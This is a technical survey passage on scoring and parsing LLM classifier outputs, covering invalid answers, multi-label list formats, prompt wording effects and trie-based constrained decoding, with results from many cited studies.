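The evaluator has to decide how to score answers that the parser could not read. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers. The parser can read 900 of them, and 810 of those are correct. The classifier's accuracy is 81% if the unreadable answers count as wrong and 90% if they are excluded.

| Treatment of invalid answers | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 810 / 900 | 90% |
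| Count them as wrong | 810 / 1,000 | 81% |
| Assign the negative class, which is right for 60 of them | (810 + 60) / 1,000 | 87% |

The second figure is the first multiplied by the compliance rate: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

The convention can also change which classifier looks better. Suppose a second classifier gives 990 valid answers, 850 of them correct. Its accuracy is lower than the first classifier's if the evaluator drops invalid answers (85.9% against 90%), but higher if the evaluator counts them as wrong (85% against 81%).

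To compute F1, the evaluator must also decide whether invalid answers count against precision. An invalid answer lowers recall because it misses the gold label, but it need not lower precision, since it assigns no label. In the example, leaving invalid answers out of precision gives a pooled precision of 810/900, a pooled recall of 810/1,000 and a micro-F1 of 0.853. If the evaluator instead treats "invalid" as an extra predicted category, each invalid answer is also a false positive, and micro-F1 falls to 0.81, the same as accuracy.

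Dropping invalid answers does little harm when they are rare. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes them, but 98.49% of its outputs were valid, and it reports the valid share for each model, task and prompt. The losses grow when a study needs a valid answer from every model. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models each gave between 0.11% and 1.74% invalid answers. The researchers discarded any software package with at least one invalid answer, which removed 2.70% of the packages. Dropping answers can also bias the result, because the texts that produce invalid answers may be harder than the rest.

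Counting invalid answers as wrong keeps every text in the test, but it mixes format failures with wrong choices. Larson and Leach used this convention and then checked its effect. Across three prompts, gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable answer for 9 of 38,377 documents and Mistral 7B for 2,771. Removing the affected documents raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about three points on every prompt but did not change which prompt worked better for any model.

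Assigning unreadable answers to a default class hides the failures more thoroughly, since every text then appears to have a valid label. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude rate texts for offensiveness and politeness. They could not parse 22 answers from GPT-4o and three from Claude, and labelled them "not offensive" or "not polite" to keep the same texts in every experimental setting. They judged the failures too few to matter.

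Of GPT-4o's 22 failures, 14 were labels written in Polish for Polish texts. Translating these labels would have preserved the model's classifications. The other eight were requests for more input, made in response to very short texts or questions. Scoring every failure as negative treats both kinds alike. This default would be riskier in a content filter, because an abusive message would get through if the model refused to label it.

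*ABCD* assigns a random label when its parser finds no answer. With two labels, each equally likely to be picked, the classifier in the example would gain about 50 correct answers and score 86%. This gain shrinks as the number of labels grows, which also makes scores on different label sets harder to compare.

### When most answers match no label

In one case from a study by Guo and Yuan, the convention determines almost the whole result. They tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion language models, which fill in blank positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each prompt contained labelled example sentences and a new sentence to classify. To see how the choice of label words affected the models, they replaced natural labels with arbitrary pairs such as "circle" and "square".

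When the labels were "right" and "left", 37% to 80% of the outputs from the diffusion model iLLaDA matched neither word, depending on the number of examples. Among the outputs that matched one of them, accuracy was 0.90 to 1.00.

Dropping the invalid outputs would make iLLaDA look like an excellent classifier, even in a setting where it gave no usable label for four texts out of five. Guo and Yuan counted invalid outputs as incorrect. Under that rule, accuracy cannot exceed 0.20 when 80% of the outputs are invalid, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing between two balanced classes. Neither scoring rule is enough on its own, because the model usually chose correctly when it wrote a label but often didn't write one. Its accuracy on the texts without a usable label is unknown.

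The labels "circle" and "square" produced the opposite problem. With eight examples in alternating order, all five models answered "circle" to almost every query, and accuracy was about 50%. Guo and Yuan call this label collapse. Because the outputs were valid but carried no information about the texts, a compliance rate would not reveal the problem and a better parser could not fix it.

### What a paper needs to report

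A reader can calculate accuracy, with invalid answers either dropped or counted as wrong, from the number of texts, the number of valid answers and the number of correct answers. F1 requires a table of gold labels against predicted labels, with an extra column for invalid answers. A paper should give these counts separately for each model, dataset and prompt, since an average can hide a setting like iLLaDA's. *TIPS* (2026) follows much of this practice. Its main scores count invalid predictions as errors, and it reports the number or share of valid predictions separately.

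A paper should document its parser as carefully as its prompt. Readers need the label strings, the patterns and the order in which the parser tries them, how it handles upper and lower case, and the rule for answers with several labels. They also need any repairs made to the answers, the default class if there is one, and the name and prompt of any extraction model. A manual check of a sample should include answers that the parser accepted, because it may have picked up a label that the model mentioned but ruled out.

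Papers should also report the token limit, because two papers that use the same model, prompt and parser could report different compliance rates if their limits differ. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's samples. The share fell to 0.6% with 4,096 tokens and to zero with 32,768.

Lyu also recommends scoring the stored outputs with a second parser, which takes little compute because the model does not have to run again. Publishing the raw outputs lets other researchers apply their own parsers.

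## Several labels at once: separators, omissions and empty lists

In a multi-label task, an answer with two labels may be correct, so a parser can't reject it as ambiguous. It has to find where each label ends and where the list ends, and determine whether an answer without labels means that none applies. There are also far more possible answers, because each of $m$ labels can be included or left out, giving $2^m$ label sets. The 14 categories in the multi-label patent dataset of Yousefiramandi and Cooney allow 16,384.

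### Writing and reading a list

The simplest separator is a comma, but it fails when a label contains one. Suppose a classifier tags film reviews by topic with the labels "acting", "music" and "costumes, hair and make-up", and the model answers `["acting", "costumes, hair and make-up"]`. A JSON parser reads two labels, because it treats everything between two quotation marks as one string. A cruder parser that removes the brackets and quotation marks and splits the rest at every comma breaks the second label in two.

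| Parser | Strings found | Labels recorded |
|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | "acting" and "costumes, hair and make-up" | Both |
| Comma splitter | "acting", "costumes" and "hair and make-up" | "acting" only |

The comma splitter discards "costumes" and "hair and make-up" because neither is in the label set. It reports no error, so the evaluation counts the label as omitted even though the model wrote it correctly.

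Slashes and brackets cause similar problems. The patent labels include "Artificial Silicon Retina (ASR) / Retinal Prostheses" and "Bionic Eye (System)". A parser that splits at slashes would cut the retina label in two, and a parser that deletes bracketed text as a comment would fail to match either label.

A JSON parser can handle commas, slashes and brackets in a label, provided the model puts the label in quotation marks. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), a study of small models reading clinical notes, lists unquoted values, missing commas and badly formed lists of values with slashes among the common JSON faults. Short codes avoid most of these problems. For example, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard writes "unsafe" and then codes such as "S1, S3", which a program can look up in a table (Praharaj and Kasundra,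 *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, 2025).

The model also has to end the list properly. In *SortBench* (2025), a test in which models sort lists, the most common fault was a missing closing bracket, with about 200 cases for both Claude models. DeepSeek-R1 often added an explanation after the list, wrote one item per line, numbered the items or used typesetting commands. The researchers needed 15 custom parsers to read all the outputs.

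Repairing the outer punctuation may not be enough to make an output valid. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, nine OpenAI and Anthropic models produced 681 outputs that failed because of a code fence, and removing the fence with a program made only 48.0% of them valid. The schemas in that study strictly limited text length. A plain list of labels doesn't need such limits, so the same repair would probably work more often on label lists.

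The model needs a fixed way to show that no label applies, such as a pair of empty brackets. Otherwise, a parser has to interpret blank answers, "none" and "no topic applies", and possibly contradictions such as "none, music". Empty lists can be the most common correct answer. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) uses a set of online comments with six toxicity labels. The average comment has 0.2 labels, so at least about four in five have none. A program that converts unreadable answers to empty lists would count most of those failures as correct, so it should store "no labels" and "unreadable" as different results.

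Repeated labels are easier to handle, because the parser can keep one copy of each. If it doesn't, a scoring program that counts every entry may credit the same correct label twice.

### Unreadable lists and incomplete lists

A low score can come from lists that the parser can't read or from lists that leave labels out. Suppose 100 texts have two gold labels each. One classifier chooses both labels correctly every time, but the parser can't read 70 of its lists and treats them as empty. Another classifier writes only readable lists but names just one correct label per text.

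| Classifier | Gold labels found | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 unreadable lists | 60 of 200 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| One label missing from every list | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The classifier with the lower score made no classification errors. A better parser could raise its score to 1.00 but would not change the other's. If the parser had failed on 50 lists instead of 70, both classifiers would have had a micro-F1 of 0.67. The share of readable lists (50% against 100%) and the average number of labels per readable list (two against one) would still distinguish them.

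Omissions are hard to spot in a single answer because a missing label can mean that the model rejected it or never considered it. Zhu, Stureborg and Dhingra (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Online Vaccine Concerns*, made some omissions visible by asking for a "Yes" or "No" beside every concern on a list. This let them distinguish format errors, where the answer wasn't a valid data structure, from incomplete predictions, where it skipped some concerns. When the model sampled its answers, their program could ask again up to ten times. The format doesn't reveal whether a "No" is correct.

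Generative classifiers don't always name too few labels. *Label-semantics Aware Generative Approach for Domain-Agnostic Multilabel Classification* (2025) compares how many texts have two gold labels with how many received two labels from its model.

| Dataset | Texts with two gold labels | Texts given two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Caves | 579 | 369 |
| SemEval | 1,486 | 1,367 |
| Reuters | 279 | 308 |
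| AAPD | 642 | 690 |
| PubMed | 50 | 105 |

The model gave two labels too rarely on Caves and SemEval and too often on the other three datasets. These counts show a tendency without checking individual labels, but a matching count doesn't mean the labels are right.

Asking a model to review the list may not recover missing labels. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B reviewed 240 sets of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. It caught 70.6% of the wrong answers the researchers had added but only 10.0% of the correct answers they had removed. It also proposed an average of 1.10 additions to each complete set. A 72-billion-parameter model found more of the missing answers only by proposing many unsupported ones. A classifier's reviewer would normally see the whole label set, which makes the task easier. But even when the researchers showed a stronger model all the candidates,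 it caught omissions less often than wrong additions.

### Letters, names or a JSON list

Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested how much the answer format matters when a model has been trained to use it. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer with single letters, full label names or a JSON list, and kept the other training settings the same. WIPO, the multi-label dataset, is named after the World Intellectual Property Organization.

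| Answer format | Micro-F1, single-label dataset | Micro-F1, multi-label WIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 0.753 | 0.262 |
| Full label names | 0.785 | 0.277 |
| JSON list | 0.850 | 0.838 |

They attribute the low scores on WIPO to parsing. With letters or names, the model often wrote a single letter or a comma-separated list. Their strict parser rejected these answers, and they scored them as wrong. A person could have read many of the lists, and a lenient parser probably could have too. Part of the gap therefore comes from the parser, though the scores don't show how much.

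Each score also comes from a single training run. In the main experiment, the same model scored 0.819 on WIPO with a JSON list, so separate runs can differ by about 0.02, much less than the 0.58 gap between letters and JSON on WIPO. On the single-label dataset, JSON has no clear advantage, because the same model reached 0.853 in the main experiment by writing a letter followed by the label name.

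They write that they constrained decoding to the label strings, but a model under that constraint could not have written the free-form lists that the parser rejected. Perhaps the constraint applied to only some of the runs. The experiment is good evidence that the format and the parser have to match, but weak evidence that writing JSON helps a model choose better labels.

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee usable lists either. Kumar trained a T5 model to write label sets for six datasets but left out the results for four of them because its output was unreliable. On the other two, the model had the highest micro-F1 of the methods compared (0.571 and 0.930).

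Readable lists can still contain the wrong labels. The GPT-5 and Claude models that Yousefiramandi and Cooney prompted almost always wrote readable lists, but their micro-F1 on WIPO was only 0.540 to 0.752.

### How a model chooses the labels in a list

With a classification head, a high score for "acting" does not lower the score for "music", but a generative model has to divide a total probability of 1 among all possible next tokens, even when several labels apply. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects lists of labels. They gave ten worked examples to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the probability of every label each time the model was about to write one.

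Usually, a single label had almost all the probability. Ma and colleagues call such distributions spiky, and they were spikiest in the larger and fine-tuned models. Labels that the models wrote second often had a probability near zero one step earlier. For a film review about acting and music, for example, a model might give "acting" 0.97 and "music" 0.01, then give "music" 0.95 after writing "acting".

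On a dataset of tweets labelled with 11 emotions, in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the next one the model wrote. When the model skipped that label, it usually left it out of the rest of the list too. A program therefore can't reliably recover the full list by taking the top few labels at the first step.

The probabilities were much the same before the last label as before earlier ones, so they were little help in predicting when a list would end. On the tweets, some models even gave the second most probable option a higher probability when they were about to stop than earlier in the list. The second label in a list was also less accurate than the first. Smaller models occasionally wrote the same label twice in a row.

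Ma and colleagues concluded that the models choose labels one at a time instead of evaluating the whole set together. To test this further, they trained a simple classifier to predict which labels the model would write from its internal state at the first label. For the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on an emotion dataset, the classifier reached a micro-F1 of 0.856 over all labels but 0.440 for labels after the first. This suggests that the model had not yet selected the later labels, although the classifier may have missed information in the internal state. All the models came from the Llama 3 family, so others may behave differently.

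### Adding up probabilities over possible lists

Token-level marginalization tries to recover the separate probability for each label that a written list lacks. It estimates how likely a label is to appear anywhere in the answer, including answers that the model didn't write. For a label $c$ and a text $x$, the marginal probability is

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{T \ni c} P(T \mid x)$$

where the sum covers every possible output $T$ that contains $c$.

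Suppose that a model could give four answers about a film review, with these invented probabilities.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| acting | 0.48 |
| acting, music | 0.32 |
| music | 0.15 |
| (empty list) | 0.05 |

Greedy decoding starts with "acting", because answers that begin with it have a total probability of 0.80. It then stops, because ending the list has a probability of 0.48/0.80 = 0.60 and adding "music" only 0.40. But answers containing "music" have a total probability of 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.47, so a program that keeps every label above 0.40 would return both.

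Real models have far too many possible outputs to add up all their probabilities, so Praharaj and Kasundra search only the likely ones. Their program extends each partial answer with the most probable next tokens. When a partial answer reaches a label, the program adds its probability to that label's total. It drops partial answers that become very improbable or too long.

The method raised Llama Guard 3's micro-F1 from 0.701 with greedy decoding to 0.768 on a synthetic dataset, and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails, an existing safety benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, also improved on both datasets. Language models wrote each synthetic text to break at least two or three safety rules. This may favour the method, because a greedy answer has more labels to miss. The search also has to run the model along many paths, which may be too slow for moderating messages in real time.

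### Listing the candidates before choosing

The order of the fields in an answer can also affect how many labels a model gives. Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, used seven domains, such as technology and organization, to classify 1,441 comments from users of a clinical decision support system in 166 South Korean hospitals. The standard prompt asked for a main domain and then a second domain or "NONE".

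One user wanted mobile access to a screening list and complained that the hospital's IT team was uncooperative. With the standard format, the model returned "technology" and "NONE", which missed the organizational problem. Choo and Hong then changed the format so that the model had to list all relevant domains before picking the main one. They also tried adding instructions to look for linking words such as "because" and to go through every domain before deciding.

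| Prompt | Single-label answers, Magistral | Single-label answers, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Standard format with extra instructions | 79.8% | 22.6% |
| All domains listed first | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| All domains listed first, with extra instructions | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Human coders gave a single domain to between 16.7% and 41.3% of comments in a sample of 150. Magistral's lowest rate falls within that range, but Qwen3's is well below it. With the list-first format, even the three-character comment "XAI" received a second domain.

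Unreadable answers can't explain these differences, because Choo and Hong restricted both models to a JSON format and all the single-label answers had a valid structure. The order of the fields may not fully explain them either. The list-first prompt also included an instruction to list any domain with a relevance of at least 2 out of 10, and this low threshold would lengthen lists by itself. The study didn't measure accuracy, so a rate close to the human one doesn't show that the models added the right domains.

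### One question per label

A program can avoid lists by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each label, such as "Does this review discuss the music?" The answers need no separator or closing bracket, the model doesn't have to copy label names, and a text that fits none of the labels gets "no" for every question. If one answer is unreadable, the program loses one decision instead of the whole list.

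*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a single JSON answer for 24 emotions and other qualities of Polish texts. Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison for 24 concerns about vaccines, and Ma and colleagues made it for emotions and moral values. The table gives micro-averaged F1 scores for Langner and colleagues, macro-averaged scores for Zhu and colleagues, and scores averaged over texts for Ma and colleagues.

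| Study | Model | One answer for all labels | One question per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langner and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, not fine-tuned | 0.300 | 0.445 |
| Langner and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Langner and colleagues | PLLuM 8B, fine-tuned | 0.897 | 0.898 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.640 | 0.618 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.771 | 0.787 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.783 | 0.775 |
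| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, emotions | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, moral values | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Separate questions helped most with the small model that hadn't been trained for the task. Langner and colleagues attribute this to errors in writing JSON, although F1 alone doesn't distinguish those from wrong labels. Another small model, CLARIN-1B, couldn't write JSON reliably but reached a micro-F1 of 0.856 with yes-or-no questions after fine-tuning. For the larger models, neither method is consistently better, and the differences are mostly small. The vaccine study had only 200 passages, so its gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

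JSON can also score higher than separate questions. When Langner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 23 labels and tested it on the one they had left out, JSON scored 0.340 and separate questions 0.178. Their gold labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and people checked only 200 of the 10,000 texts.

Asking about one label at a time removes the effect of a label's position in the list. Kumar tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, with a prompt that listed 28 emotion labels, each with a blank to fill with "yes" or "no". The model filled the first blank with "yes" for 99.4% of texts, although that emotion applied to only about 5% of them. When Kumar reordered the labels, the excess "yes" answers moved to whichever label came first. On a news dataset where the model had the same problem, asking about each label separately raised macro-F1 from 0.109 to 0.382 but barely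 changed micro-F1.

The main drawback of separate questions is that they take more requests and input tokens. For each vaccine passage, Zhu and colleagues needed 24 requests and about 4,100 input tokens with separate questions, compared with one request and about 1,180 input tokens for a single answer. Separate questions used fewer output tokens, about 25 instead of 319.

Prefix caching reduces the computation spent on input. A server can process the instructions and the text once, then reuse the stored result for every question about that text, provided that the label comes at the end of the prompt. With prefix caching, Langner and colleagues found that asking separate questions was faster than requesting JSON for short texts, but the advantage shrank as the texts grew longer.

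If the labels form groups, a program can also skip most of the questions. Zhu and colleagues first asked about five broad concerns in one request, then followed up only on those the model found in the passage. With GPT-4, this scored 0.786, almost the same as 24 separate questions, and used about an eighth of the input tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly lower this way than with separate questions (0.597 against 0.618). A wrong "no" for a broad concern rules out every specific concern beneath it.

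## Changing the prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to get more readable answers. It requires no training or access to token probabilities, so it also works with models that companies offer only as an online service. Common advice is to keep the prompt concise, but this can mean two things.

### Two meanings of "concise"

A "concise prompt" can mean a short prompt or one that requires a short answer. "Is this review very positive, neutral or very negative?" is short, but a full sentence would be a natural reply. Cook and Song's prompts have several sections of context, format rules and options, but they require a short answer through instructions such as "Favor complete brevity."

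Asking for a short answer is a direct way to discourage stray text. In an earlier example, greedy decoding began with "The" (probability 0.40) instead of "very" (0.35), so an instruction to write only the label would need to shift only a little probability from "The" to "very" to change the output. Asking for brevity can still fail, because an answer such as "Answer: neutral" is already short but contains stray text. It might even lead a model to shorten "very positive" to "positive", which replaces stray text with label drift.

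The length of the prompt does not directly determine the length of the answer. A shorter prompt might help a small model because it contains fewer instructions to follow at once. But shortening the prompt can also remove the sentence that specifies the answer's format, or make the exact label names less prominent.

### A large test of shorter prompts

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested shorter prompts, not demands for shorter answers. They combined four choices to make 16 versions of each prompt:

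- with or without definitions of the categories
- asking for a label or for a numerical score for each label
- with or without a request for an explanation
- standard or concise wording

GPT-3 paraphrased the standard prompts in about half as many words to make the concise versions, which were then checked by hand for missing information.

The experiment tested the prompts on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon 7B. The models classified comments by toxicity (two labels), film reviews by sentiment (five), tweets by stance towards a rumour (four) and news headlines by framing (nine). The sentiment task had only eight prompts because no definitions were available. In total, the experiment produced 362,928 annotations.

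A program searched each output for label names and counted the output as compliant if it found exactly one. For score prompts, the output needed at least one label and scores that added up to between 0.99 and 1.01. "The answer is neutral" would therefore count as compliant, so these rates don't measure how often the model added stray text.

| Task | Falcon 7B, standard → concise | PaLM 2, standard → concise | ChatGPT, standard → concise |
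|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 88.1% → 87.3% | 99.6% → 99.7% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Sentiment | 63.5% → 60.6% | 96.0% → 73.6% | 99.9% → 98.3% |
| Rumour stance | 42.2% → 46.5% | 74.4% → 97.0% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| News frames | 50.7% → 52.0% | 26.3% → 14.9% | 93.5% → 94.8% |

When the prompt was shortened, ChatGPT's compliance barely changed, while PaLM 2's fell by 22 percentage points on sentiment and rose by 23 on rumour stance. These figures average label prompts and score prompts together, but because no rate can exceed 100%, the published averages for each type show where most of the change occurred. On sentiment, PaLM 2's compliance with label prompts must have fallen from at least 91.9% to at most 62.1%. On rumour stance, its label-prompt compliance can have changed by only about five points, so nearly all the gain came from score prompts.

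The sentiment failures may have occurred mostly because the model used coarser labels than those listed. Atreja and colleagues found that PaLM 2 sometimes wrote "negative", for example, when the list contained only finer labels such as "very negative". They did not check whether this caused the drop with concise prompts.

### Scores, definitions and explanations

Asking for scores usually lowered compliance. Falcon's rate on news frames fell from 83.3% with labels to 19.4% with scores, and ChatGPT's fell from 99.9% to 88.4%. Models often gave every label the same score or gave scores that added up to more than 1. The parser also caused some of the failures. It looked for numbers between 0 and 1, so it rejected a ChatGPT answer that gave percentages. PaLM 2 was an exception on sentiment, where asking for scores raised its compliance from 77.0% to 92.6%.

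Adding definitions to the prompt raised ChatGPT's compliance when classifying news frames from 89.8% to 98.5% and its accuracy from 53.2% to 67.8%. On the same task, it lowered Falcon's compliance from 65.0% to 37.7% and PaLM 2's from 40.4% to 0.7%. PaLM 2 often refused this task, but Atreja and colleagues also suggest that including several definitions made the instructions harder to follow.

Asking for an explanation raised compliance by more than two percentage points in five of the 12 combinations of model and task. PaLM 2's rate on sentiment, for example, rose from 77.9% to 91.7%. Falcon answered one rumour prompt with just "(0.5)" when it wasn't asked for an explanation, but named the "support" class when it was. The extra text did little harm because the program ignored everything after the word "explanation", but a strict parser would have rejected these answers.

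The explanations also changed which labels the models chose. ChatGPT labelled 19.7% of the film reviews neutral without an explanation and 54.4% with one, and its accuracy on compliant answers fell from 46.1% to 36.2%. Falcon labelled 78.4% of comments toxic without an explanation and 91.6% with one. ChatGPT's accuracy on rumour stance, however, rose from 59.6% to 63.7%.

These models date from 2023, so their compliance rates say little about current ones.

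### Instructions to write only the label

Many recent prompts tell the model to write only the label, but researchers rarely test the same prompt without that instruction. In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, Yousefiramandi and Cooney wrote that a fine-tuned model could add explanatory text, and that they limited this by keeping prompts "concise and consistent" with those used in training. They had also trained the model on the exact labels and told it to output nothing else. They did not test these measures separately, so their results can't show whether concise prompts helped.

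Cook and Song's models sometimes added bullet points, "Answer:" or Markdown formatting despite the instruction to respond with "ONLY the answer". The models may have copied this formatting from the prompts, which listed the options as bullet points under Markdown headings and ended with a line that began with "Answer". Cook and Song used one prompt for each method and dataset, so they did not test this explanation.

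Some researchers also set a low token limit. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rated online comments by choosing a letter, usually with a limit of five output tokens. A program took the first standalone capital letter that matched an option. The limit prevents long explanations but not a short preamble, and the program would record an answer that began "A rude comment" as option A.

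In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), Maiti and Chowdhury showed how much the wording of formatting instructions can matter. They asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories. Each answer had to be a JSON object with the label, a short supporting quotation and three key phrases. They wrote four versions of the prompt that were meant to be equivalent, all requiring JSON and no other text, and ran each version three times.

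The table shows how often a program could extract valid JSON for four of the models.

| Model | Original prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |

The other four models stayed above 84% with every wording. Random variation does not explain Qwen's drop, because for 98.4% of the excerpts its output was either valid JSON in all three runs of the original prompt or invalid in all three. Rewording the prompt hardly changed Qwen's choice of category. When a lenient parser also read labels from broken JSON, each rewording gave the same label as the original prompt for 94% to 95% of the excerpts.

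However, the four prompts were not quite equivalent. The original and the second rewording called the key phrases a "list", but the first and third rewordings did not, and Qwen's JSON broke mostly with those two. In the published example of a failure, Qwen wrote three phrases separated by commas but left out the square brackets that mark a JSON list. The missing word may therefore explain much of Qwen's drop. A classifier that returns only a label would not have this problem. The explanation does not fit Llama 3, which did well with the third rewording, where the word was missing, and badly with the second, where it was present.

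No model returned JSON alone in more than 15.4% of its answers under any prompt, and Falcon3 7B never did. For the other models, typically about one in seven extractable answers had no extra text. Such similar rates across unrelated models suggest that something in the shared setup contributed, so these results may overstate how often models ignore the instruction.

### Output templates

A template shows the model the form of the answer, such as a JSON object with an empty field for the label. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models extract names and other details from text as JSON, XML or plain pairs of field and value. F1 varied by 2 to 46 points between formats, depending on the model and dataset. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) also reports large differences between formats, and no format was consistently best across its more than 280 information extraction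 experiments.

The choice of template seems to matter less for single-label classification than for extraction, which requires longer and more varied answers. The nine larger models that Cook and Song tested had a mean accuracy of 0.724 when they wrote the bare label and 0.723 when they put it in JSON, and no model's accuracy differed by more than 0.012 between the two formats. The two small Llama models each gained 0.028 in accuracy with JSON. Lepagnol and colleagues recommend choosing a format for each model and dataset by testing on a small set of labelled texts, which would also work for classification.

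### Worked examples

Examples in the prompt show the model what an answer looks like. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) describes how to present them as an invented conversation, in which each user message contains a text and each reply contains its label. The model then sees several replies in the required form before it writes its own.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured how examples in the prompt affect the rate of unreadable answers, using Halterman and Keith's three political datasets. The prompts told Mistral 7B to write only the label. Some versions also included the 8, 10 or 20 labelled training texts most similar to the text being classified. The table shows the share of answers with no readable label.

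| Label information in the prompt | Party manifestos | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names | 6.6% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Codebook | 5.6% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Examples | 16.4% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Label names and examples | 4.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Codebook and examples | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Examples reduced unreadable answers on all three datasets when the prompt also contained the label names or the codebook. Without either, examples made unreadable answers much more common on the manifestos. That dataset had 49 labels, and the eight examples covered only about four of them on average, so the prompt omitted most of the label names the model was supposed to use.

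Reducing unreadable answers did not always improve classification. On the manifestos, adding the label names to a prompt that had only examples lowered Mistral's share of unreadable answers by almost 12 points, but its weighted F1 also fell, from 0.555 to 0.519. The label names evidently led the model to give more wrong labels. The same change made almost no difference to the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B (0.610 against 0.612).

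Examples also affect which category a model chooses. Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the examples, such as "PROTEST" and "RALLY", and left the texts unchanged. Given only these examples, the models switched 45% to 89% of the predictions that had used either label, depending on the model and dataset. An example with the wrong label can therefore teach the right format and still cause classification errors.

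The examples should also use the format that the instructions ask for, unlike those in the STRIDE prompts.

### Valid labels that change with the prompt

A prompt that produces only valid labels can still make the classification depend on irrelevant details. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters news reports in which one political actor did something to another. The models had to assign each action to one of 15 categories, such as aid, threat or protest. Given only the category names, the models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633.

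Asking for step-by-step reasoning had less consistent effects. It lowered the mean macro-F1 from 0.633 to 0.477 on the full dataset, but accuracy on a subset of 312 texts was slightly higher with it (0.642 against 0.619). He et al. counted unreadable answers as wrong, so format failures could account for part of the drop.

Better scores with definitions don't prove that a model follows them. Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow definitions by moving each one to a different label. Mistral 7B chose the label that now had the matching definition for only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset. It chose the original label for 21% to 56%, and most of its remaining answers were other valid labels. At most 8.6% of its answers were invalid, so a compliance check would have found few problems.

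He and colleagues made a smaller change, reversing the order of the codebook entries while keeping each label with its own definition. On the 312 texts, this changed 21.2% of predictions with the detailed codebook and 25.5% with the shorter one, averaged over the four models. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

Accuracy with the detailed codebook rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, a net gain of about two correct answers per model, while about 66 predictions changed. Some answers went from wrong to right, others from right to wrong, and some may have gone from one wrong category to another. Anyone who uses the individual labels as data could therefore get different results from the two versions. Running a sample of texts with the codebook in both orders would reveal the problem without gold labels.

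## How constrained decoding works

Better prompts make invalid answers rarer but can't rule them out, because the model still gives some probability to tokens that don't belong to any label. Constrained decoding rules them out during generation. Before the system picks each token, a program blocks every token that would break the format or produce an answer outside the label set. The model can't write "The reviewer loved this film." because no label begins with "The". This requires control over how the system picks tokens, so users must run an open model themselves or use a provider that offers the feature.

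### Masking with a trie

The program first splits each label string into tokens and stores the results in a trie, a tree in which labels with the same beginning share a path. The three film-review labels give this trie:

```
start
├── very
│   ├── positive ── end
│   └── negative ── end
└── neutral ── end
```

Generation then goes through these steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
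2. The program sets the probability to zero for every token that doesn't continue a path in the trie. This is the mask.
3. The program divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalization.
4. The program picks a token, moves to that point in the trie and returns to the first step, unless the token was the end token.

At the start, the mask allows only "very" and "neutral". After "neutral", it allows only the end token, so the model can't add an explanation. When one label is the beginning of another, as with "positive" and "positive with reservations", the mask must allow both the end token and "with" after "positive". Some models have more than one end token, and Cook and Song combined these into a single branch of the trie.

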